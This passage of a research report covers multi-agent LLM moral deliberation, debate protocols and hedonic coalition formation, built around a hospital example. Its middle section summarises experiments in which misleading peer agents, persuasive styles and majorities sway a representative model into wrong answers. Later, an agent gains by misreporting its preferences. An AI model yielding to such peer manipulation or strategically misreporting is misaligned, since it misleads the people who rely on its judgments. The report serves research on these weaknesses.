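| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Working alone, the most permissive model, QwQ, gave personal dilemmas an average rating of 3.56, and the strictest, GPT-4.1, gave them 2.66. Both averages are below the neutral rating of 4, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean approval.

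Ratings moved much further in one published discussion, about a parent in occupied territory who must give up one of two children to be killed or lose both. The first agent rated choosing one child at 2 and the second rated it at 3. Their next ratings were 4 and 5, and both ended at 6, after which one moved to 7 in private. From the fifth message on, they mostly praised and repeated each other's points, adding only vague ideas such as "personal growth". Neither ever argued the opposite side. Voting on their opening ratings or averaging them could not have produced a 6.

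The experiment does not show how much of the shift comes from talking to another agent. Group members reconsidered the dilemma several times and were told to seek consensus, while solitary agents rated it once. A lone agent that reconsidered its own rating six times would be a useful comparison. The shift did not extend to every kind of dilemma. On a separate set that contrasted actions with omissions, Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more accepting of harmful actions, but Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma groups became less accepting of harmful omissions.

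### Possible causes of the shift

Human groups also tend to accept more harm for a greater benefit than individuals do. Psychologists have suggested that being in a group reduces stress, or that a feeling of connection makes people more willing to sacrifice an outsider. In a 2025 study cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, Marta Rokosz and colleagues tested several explanations and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals but did not care less about norms.

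Keshmirian and colleagues applied the same test to language models. The test separately varies whether an action has the best consequences and whether it breaks a norm. Across the six models, acceptance rose significantly only for actions that had the best consequences and broke no norm, which resembles the human pattern. But GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of actions that broke a norm for the best result. The researchers conclude that the models shift for different reasons, with some becoming more impartial and others less sensitive to norms.

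The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. According to the paper's text, groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone, but its figures for this trait are negative for five of the six models. The figures for willingness to use harm as a means are positive for five of the six. If positive figures mean higher scores in groups, as they do in the main results, discussion made most models less impartial and more willing to use harm. If the signs are reversed, discussion made most models less willing to use harm, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding.

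An analysis of the agents' wording was also inconclusive. One program classed 39% of solitary arguments as expressing disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments. Another found that approval rose from 12% to 33%, but it may have detected compliments between agents rather than approval of the harmful act.

Whatever the cause, the same model can judge an act differently in a group than alone, even if the group consists of its own copies. A hospital that tested each agent separately before deploying it could therefore miss how the agents would judge together.

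### Debates between different models

Agents that run on different models may disagree from the start. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They had up to four rounds to agree and were instructed not to change a verdict just to reach consensus.

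In one format, two models gave their verdicts simultaneously and then saw each other's explanations. GPT and Gemini agreed immediately on 53.6% of the conflicts, agreed later on 29.0% and never agreed on 17.4%. GPT changed its first verdict in six debates, while Gemini changed its verdict in 412. At least 284 of their 290 later agreements were therefore on GPT's original verdict. In GPT's debates with Claude, at least 214 of the 245 later agreements were on GPT's original verdict.

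GPT was also the most lenient of the three. It cleared the writer in about 80% of its first verdicts, compared with just over half for the other two. A hospital that paired it with a stricter model would mostly get GPT's verdicts rather than a compromise.

In the other format, the models spoke in turn, so the later ones saw earlier verdicts. GPT and Gemini both conformed strongly to the others. GPT apparently sticks to a verdict it has already given but readily adopts one it sees first, so the speaking order can decide the outcome. An operator could detect this without knowing the correct answer by repeating a moral debate in several orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

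The researchers also checked whether agreement on a verdict came with agreement on values. Another model listed up to five values behind each explanation, and they measured the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of values in both by the number in either. Two lists of five with three values in common score 3/7, or about 0.43. Similarity rose by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with 6–17% in debates that stayed deadlocked.

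The models may therefore have adopted some of each other's reasons, or may have given in first and then found new justifications. The labels are also imprecise. When a human and the labelling model listed the values in the same explanations, their lists had an average similarity of only 0.53.

### How peers sway the agent that answers

In some systems, one agent consults the others and then answers for the group. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily peers can mislead such a representative. The representative read the answers and reasons of five peers, some of which were instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. In the main test, the peers and the representative ran on the same model. The table shows how often the representative was right.

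| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, humanities exam | Claude 3.5 Haiku, humanities exam | GPT-4o, gender questions without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 48.7% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 49.3% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 45.0% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 36.0% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 21.3% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 18.0% | 16.7% |

The last column comes from a test of stereotypes in which the text does not give enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". One or two misleading peers had little effect on accuracy, but it fell sharply once they formed a majority. Reasoning at length did not prevent the drop. On similar questions about race, the reasoning model o4-mini was right 98.6% of the time with two misleading peers, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

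Its peers' expertise also influenced the representative, although nobody told it which peers were experts. When three misleading peers ran on the small model Qwen2.5 7B, a representative on the same model got 29.9% of exam questions right. Its score fell to 22.6% when the peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, but only to 25.2% when they ran on GPT-4o, which is generally more capable. This may be because arguments are more persuasive between models of the same family.

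Length had a less consistent effect. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender questions whose answer was in the text, but by less than two points on exam questions. Claims of authority and appeals to logic also lowered this model's exam scores. Those two styles and emotional language each lowered its accuracy by up to seven points on stereotype questions when the text didn't give enough evidence to answer, but had no effect when the text gave the answer. The smaller Qwen model was largely unaffected by these styles.

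These losses of accuracy have no direct counterpart on a contested moral question, and following a majority of independent and usually reliable peers can be reasonable. The concern about stability still applies, because the verdict on a patient's record should not depend on whether one side wrote three paragraphs or added another copy of its agent.

Peers may influence models even more on moral questions. When all five peers were misleading, five of the six models did worse on gender questions if the text gave too little evidence to answer them than if it gave enough. Clear evidence thus seems to make models somewhat harder to mislead, and disputes over values often lack such evidence. This is an inference, because none of the tests involved a contested moral dilemma.

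### Voting, consensus and a judge

A group can also decide by a fixed procedure, without a representative. Kaesberg (2024) compared three kinds of procedure in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. In each discussion, three copies of a Llama 3 model played different experts.

Under voting, the agents discuss the question for three rounds, write their final answers and then vote. Under consensus, each agent agrees or disagrees with the previous answer, and the discussion ends once enough of them agree. Under the judge procedure, the agents write final answers after three rounds, and a new agent reads them and writes its own. The table shows the scores for the larger version of Llama 3, averaged over three forms of voting and three levels of consensus. It also includes a single agent that reasoned step by step, for comparison.

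| Test | Voting | Consensus | Judge | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
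| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Advanced mathematics | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

No procedure was best on every test, and the single agent beat all three averages on five of the seven. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. That figure is for the smaller Llama model, and most of the lead comes from the murder mysteries, where the model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. With the larger model, voting led by an average of 4.4 points on the same three tests.

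Such scores cannot show which procedure suits a moral question, but the agents' behaviour under each procedure is informative. On the general knowledge test, groups that needed unanimity reached it in the first round 59.5% of the time. Under approval voting, which let agents support as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision because the agents often approved everything. When agents agree this readily, their agreement is weak evidence that their ethics are compatible.

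The procedures also treat dissent differently. A two-to-one vote records that one agent objected. Unanimous consensus requires the objector to give way, so its objection is lost unless someone keeps the transcript. A judge always reaches a decision, but it may write an answer that none of the agents gave, and on a moral question this could replace their ethics with its own. The 2026 survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* found that 20.6% of debate systems settle by consensus and 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, so the choice of procedure affects many existing designs.

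Having each agent draft an answer before seeing the others' helps with both kinds of question. In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, it raised accuracy by up to 3.3%. On a moral question, the drafts also show what each agent thought before the discussion began. Accuracy tended to fall slightly when the agents had to discuss for more rounds before voting, so longer discussion is not a reliable substitute for independent drafts.

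### One model in several moral roles

A hospital might try to ensure a range of views by running three copies of one model and telling one to put privacy first, another health and the third the patient's wishes. On factual questions, extra copies add little. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and two agents each consider the same one 80% likely. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If they rely on the same evidence, it stays at 80%.

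Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that, for multiple-choice questions, neither voting nor debate can be more informative than the agents' pooled private information. Copies of a model have most of this information in common. The proof assumes that each question has a correct answer, so it does not apply to disputes over values. Even so, if three copies of a model approve of a disclosure, their approvals are not three independent moral judgements.

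A designer can easily make copies of one model start from different positions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes discussions among 25 agents that all ran on the same model and had roles such as nurse, teacher and shop owner. The researchers assigned 12 agents to each side of a moral or political question and left one neutral.

According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), agents with assigned personas become more alike as they debate, and using different model families makes only a minor difference. A group can then appear to have reconciled opposing views when its members never disagreed much. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that personas increased one measure of opinion diversity by 82% in a multi-turn set-up but by only 15% in a multi-agent one.

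*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) offers more support for mixing models. Its simulations of policy debates produced much less artificial consensus when each value perspective ran on a different model. The paper describes copies of one model with different prompts as "the same reasoner asked to wear different hats". It also notes that mixing models had not reduced convergence in earlier debates about factual questions, so the benefit may be specific to disputes over values.

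The Reddit debates support part of each view. The three models initially disagreed on between a third and a half of the conflicts, so different models can bring different moral judgements, but most of these disagreements disappeared within four rounds. The differences were also accidental. GPT was more lenient than Gemini, which does not make either a good advocate for a particular value such as privacy or health. In the fishing experiment by Gupta and colleagues, too, the choice of model mattered more than the ethics it was prompted to follow.

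The hospital could test whether a moral role affects a copy's judgments by privately collecting each copy's verdicts, before and after a discussion, on cases its prompt does not mention. If the role has an effect, the privacy advocate should give different verdicts from a copy with no role and should keep its position unless it encounters a new fact or argument. A prompt that forbade it to change its mind could also keep it disagreeing, but that disagreement would come from the designer.

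A prompted copy of the model can still present the case for privacy before the hospital decides whether to share the record, much as an avatar does in the Jiminy advisor. But the hospital cannot learn whether agents with independent ethics would approve of sharing it by asking one model three times.

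## Forming groups when agents follow different ethics

Agents that cannot agree on whether to share the patient's record could form separate groups instead. Each agent would choose whom to work with, and agents with incompatible ethics would no longer need to make a joint decision. Coalition formation theory describes which groups stay together when their members are free to leave.

### Hedonic games

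In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to, including the one that contains only itself. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) credits the idea to a 1980 paper by the economists Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg. The outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one coalition. With *n* agents, each has 2^(*n*−1) coalitions to rank, or 4 for three agents and 512 for ten.

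A partition is stable if no agent moves, and definitions of stability differ in which moves they count. Under Nash stability, an agent moves without needing anyone's consent whenever it would rather join another existing coalition or be alone. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (2022) defines a partition as core stable if no set of agents could form a new coalition that makes all of them better off.

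Suppose the three hospital agents are choosing partners for a home-care service. Their rankings are adapted from a game that Boissier and colleagues use in a proof in their 2018 report.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Below that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | All three | Alone | Either pair |
| Physician's assistant | With the scheduling agent | All three | Alone, then with the monitoring agent |
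| Scheduling agent | With the assistant | All three | Alone, then with the monitoring agent |

The assistant and the scheduling agent share records readily. They would rather work without a colleague that objects, but they prefer the full team to working alone. The two tests give different results.

| Partition | Nash stability | Core |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Stable | The assistant and the scheduling agent leave together |
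| Assistant with scheduling agent, monitoring agent alone | The monitoring agent joins them | Stable |
| Monitoring agent in a pair, third agent alone | The monitoring agent leaves | The monitoring agent leaves |
| All three alone | The assistant joins the scheduling agent | The assistant and the scheduling agent team up |

Under Nash stability, the assistant can only leave by itself, so it cannot get away from the monitoring agent without ending up alone. Under core stability, the assistant and the scheduling agent can leave together, and the monitoring agent cannot follow without their consent.

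Some games have no stable partition. If one of two agents wants company and the other wants to be alone, the first keeps joining and the second keeps leaving, so no partition is Nash-stable. The core can also be empty. Suppose the three agents prefer any pair to the full team and the full team to being alone. The assistant most wants to pair with the scheduling agent, the scheduling agent with the monitoring agent, and the monitoring agent with the assistant. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather pair with the agent left out, which would accept because it prefers any pair to being alone. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Aziz and Brandl, 2012) identifies restrictions on the rankings that guarantee a stable partition, but a designer cannot impose them on other people's agents.

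### A different test for each agent

A stability test assumes something about how agents behave. Nash stability assumes they are individualists, while other tests assume they ask permission. Standard theory applies one test to all agents, but Boissier and colleagues let each agent choose from eight.

| Test | The agent leaves its coalition if |
|---|---|
| Individual rationality | It would rather be alone |
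| Nash stability | It prefers another existing coalition or being alone |
| Individual stability | The same, and the agents it joins accept it |
| Contractual Nash stability | It prefers the move, and the agents it leaves are no worse off |
| Individual contractual stability | It prefers the move, and neither group objects |
| Core stability | It can form a coalition that all the members prefer |
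| Optimality | It is not in its favourite coalition |
| Pareto optimality | Another partition would suit it better and leave nobody worse off |

A partition is consensually stable if no agent has a reason to leave by its own test. In the home-care example, suppose the monitoring agent uses Nash stability and the other two use core stability. No partition is then stable. The other two leave the full team to work as a pair, and the monitoring agent, whose test lets it join without permission, rejoins them. If the monitoring agent uses core stability and the others use Nash stability, both the full team and the pair are stable. The agents' rankings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which agents' tests let them join without permission.

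Consensus on these terms can also leave everyone worse off. Boissier and colleagues describe a game in which two agents work together and a third works alone, even though all three would prefer to be one team. The third agent moves only if it would rather be alone, so it never tries to join. The other two consider only moves by a single agent, and neither can create the full team by moving alone. No agent moves, so the partition is stable.

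### Conceding a test

If no partition satisfies everyone's test, some agents may accept a less demanding test. In the second model, each agent therefore ranks the tests as well as the coalitions. A partition gives an agent the value 1 if it passes the agent's favourite test, 2 if it fails that test but passes the second, and so on, and infinity if it passes none of the tests on the agent's list. The best partition minimises the largest value, then the second largest, and so on. Boissier and colleagues call this leximax stability.

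Suppose the monitoring agent ranks Nash stability first and individual stability second, so it would accept needing permission to join a group as its second choice. The other two agents rank core stability first and Nash stability second.

| Partition | Monitoring agent | Assistant | Scheduling agent | Sorted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Assistant with scheduling agent, monitoring agent alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

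Every other partition gives at least one agent an infinite value. The largest value is 2 in both rows, but the second row has the smaller second value, so the monitoring agent concedes and works alone.

Vallée and Bonnet (2018), in *Jeux de coalitions hédoniques à concepts de solution multiples*, ask whether agents could gain by misreporting how they rank the tests. In this example, the monitoring agent could gain by listing only Nash stability. The pair would then get an infinite value, and the full team would be the only partition left. The monitoring agent would get its first choice by hiding its willingness to ask permission, and the two agents that reported their flexibility would have to concede.

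Conceding also does not guarantee a solution. Vallée and Bonnet prove that a solution exists if all agents list the same test and that test can always be satisfied. Individual rationality, Pareto optimality and individual contractual stability are such tests. They suggest that agents put individual rationality last, which means accepting that everyone may end up working alone.

### How often a stable partition exists

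Ten agents can form 115,975 partitions, so checking them all soon becomes impractical as agents are added. Checking one partition is quick for every test except Pareto optimality, which requires comparing it with all the others. Deciding whether any consensually stable partition exists is NP-complete if no agent uses the Pareto test, so no known method is fast in every case. If some agents do use it, Boissier and colleagues place the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a partition such that, for every alternative, a condition holds?" They place checking for leximax stability one level higher, in Π₃ᵖ. These are worst cases, and Boissier and colleagues expect that it will usually be easy to determine whether a solution with concessions exists.

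They generated 1,000 random games for each group size from three to seven to find out how often agents reach consensus. They drew both the rankings and the agents' tests uniformly at random. The table gives the average number of partitions per game that met each standard.

| Agents | Possible partitions | Nash-stable | Core-stable | Consensually stable | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
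| 3 | 5 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 2.19 | 18.35 |
| 7 | 877 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 6.05 | 171.90 |

The average number of consensually stable partitions grew with the number of agents, but the share of games with at least one fell from about 80% with three agents to just over 40% with seven. Large groups therefore tended to have either many such partitions or none. With seven agents, 86% of the consensually stable partitions were also Pareto-optimal, so situations in which everyone waits for someone else were uncommon.

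Vallée and Bonnet report that 60% of 10,000 random five-agent games needed no concession. Small concessions settled most of the rest. One agent had to accept its second-ranked test in 31% of all games, and two agents did in 7%. Overall, 98% of five-agent games and 89% of seven-agent games needed at most two concessions.

These figures probably overstate how easily agents agree. The simulated agents ranked all eight tests, which guaranteed a solution, and were as likely to put an undemanding test first as a strict one. In the first set of simulations, none of the 1,000 five-agent games had a partition that gave every agent its favourite coalition, so every game would have required a concession if all agents had put optimality first. Vallée and Bonnet acknowledge that realistic rankings would have more structure and that larger groups need testing.

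### Liberty, altruism and hedonism

The eight tests come from game theory, and all assume that an agent moves only to benefit itself. Boissier and colleagues therefore break the tests into conditions on a move and recombine these to express moral values. *R* means that the moving agent prefers the result, *A* that the agents it joins prefer it, and *D* that the agents it leaves behind prefer it. A minus sign weakens a condition from "better off" to "no worse off".

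Liberty is then *A*⁻ ∧ *D*⁻, where ∧ means "and". The rule follows John Stuart Mill and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which defines liberty as the freedom to do anything that does not harm others. Hedonism is *R* ∧ *A* ∧ *D*. This rule follows the writer Nicolas de Chamfort, who advised people to enjoy themselves and give enjoyment without harming anyone. Altruism requires a new condition, that at least one other agent gains and no other agent loses. It covers only moves by a single agent, since demanding that others join a sacrifice is not altruistic.

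The table shows each rule applied to all three home-care agents. *Modélisation de valeurs humaines* (Vallée, Bonnet and de Swarte, 2018) identifies egoism with Nash stability.

| Rule | The agent moves if | Stable partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | It moves alone and gains | All three together |
| Liberty | Nobody it joins or leaves behind is worse off | Assistant with scheduling agent |
| Altruism | It moves alone, another agent gains and no other agent loses | Assistant with scheduling agent |
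| Hedonism | It gains, and so does everyone it joins or leaves behind | Both of these |

Egoists stay in the full team. Under liberty, the monitoring agent leaves because the other two are happier without it. Under hedonism, all three stay together because the monitoring agent would be worse off if it left or if the other two abandoned it. If the other two are already working as a pair, however, the monitoring agent cannot join them because that would make them worse off. Hedonists therefore keep whichever arrangement they start with.

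The result for liberty is strange because a libertarian agent in this model makes every move open to it that doesn't harm others, even one that harms itself. People usually understand liberty only as permission to make such moves. If the agent also had to gain from a move before making it, the full team would be stable.

The same feature means that libertarian agents may never settle. Suppose one of two agents wants company and the other wants to be alone. When they are apart, the one that wants to be alone may join the other, which welcomes it. When they are together, the one that wants company may leave, which pleases its partner. Two altruists face the same problem, and Vallée and colleagues compare them to two polite people who each insist that the other go first. The researchers also explain that an altruist is not allowed to help one agent at another's expense because it would then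 have an equally good reason to reverse the move for the sake of the agent it had harmed.

A hedonistic society, by contrast, always has a stable partition. Every hedonistic move makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so the agents can never return to an earlier partition and must eventually stop. Boissier and colleagues also state that every Nash-stable partition is stable among hedonists, but this is not true when agents can move together. If three agents gain only when all three cooperate, working apart is Nash-stable, but hedonists would form a group.

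Vallée and colleagues use an example of four travellers and two cars to show that agents with different values can form a stable partition. Alice follows liberty, Bob hedonism, Charles egoism and David altruism. The partition that puts Alice with Charles and Bob with David is stable, although it is Charles's first choice and only Bob's fifth of eight. Bob would rather join Alice and Charles, and Alice would be very happy with that, but he stays because Charles and David would be worse off. An egoist in Bob's place would have moved. An agent that follows considerate rules can therefore be at a disadvantage when others do not follow them.

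Researchers have yet to connect these rules to the rest of an agent's ethics. Boissier and colleagues separately developed a model in which agents base trust on ethical judgements, and that trust could be used to rank partners. Vallée and colleagues proposed giving agents several ranked values instead of one, and designing protocols that let agents find a stable partition themselves. Guéneron and Bonnet (2024) pursue the second idea in *Un protocole de concessions monotones pour la formation distribuée de coalitions*, where agents form coalitions through successive concessions.

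### Disputes that remain after agents separate

Separation works best when each group's conduct affects only its own members. Hedonic games assume this. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) calls it a non-externalities condition, under which agents do not care how outsiders are grouped. Under this condition, the monitoring agent must be indifferent between working alone while the other two work together and working alone while they work separately. But it might object strongly if the other two use their partnership to share patients' records.

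*Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2023) describes a wider class of games in which agents rank whole partitions, so the monitoring agent could express this objection. The designer would have to decide whether disapproval counts as harm. If it does, a liberty rule that protects outsiders would stop the other two agents from working together, and if it doesn't, the objection has no effect. The patient has no say in either case because the patient is not a player.

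Some resources remain shared however the agents divide into groups. Once one group has disclosed the patient's record, the other cannot keep it private. Similarly, if a lake regrows 100 fish a season, two groups can take 50 each without depleting it. If one group takes 80 because its ethics allow it, the other has to cut its catch to 20 to preserve the stock. The group with the stricter ethics then bears the whole burden of conservation, and leaving the coalition does not reduce it.

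Separation can also leave some agents without partners. In the core partition, the monitoring agent works alone because the others dislike its objections, so their team loses the member most likely to notice a violation. A designer could try to protect such agents by choosing the partition that is best for the worst-off agent. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) studies this goal, known as egalitarian welfare. Rankings alone are a poor guide to it because they don't show how bad each outcome is for an agent. In the home-care example, the worst-off agent gets its second choice whether the three work together or the monitoring agent works alone. But the monitoring agent's second choice may mean having no work, while for the other two it means putting up with an awkward colleague.

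Groups with incompatible rules may also have to deal with each other. Boissier and colleagues mention organisations that can reach their goals only by collaborating, which revives the original conflict, now between groups. If the assistant's team needs glucose readings that only the monitoring agent has, the two sides again disagree over whether to share a record. Some ethics rule out peaceful separation. The Sheriff of Nottingham's Soldiers exist to enforce a ban on all stealing, so they will pursue the Merry Men wherever they go.

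The hospital agents have an easier problem, because the monitoring agent is trying to protect its own patients' records rather than police every other team. The two sides could agree that a record keeps the restrictions of the group it came from, as the confidential file did in Abdullah X's experiment. They would still need a system that both trust to check each transfer.
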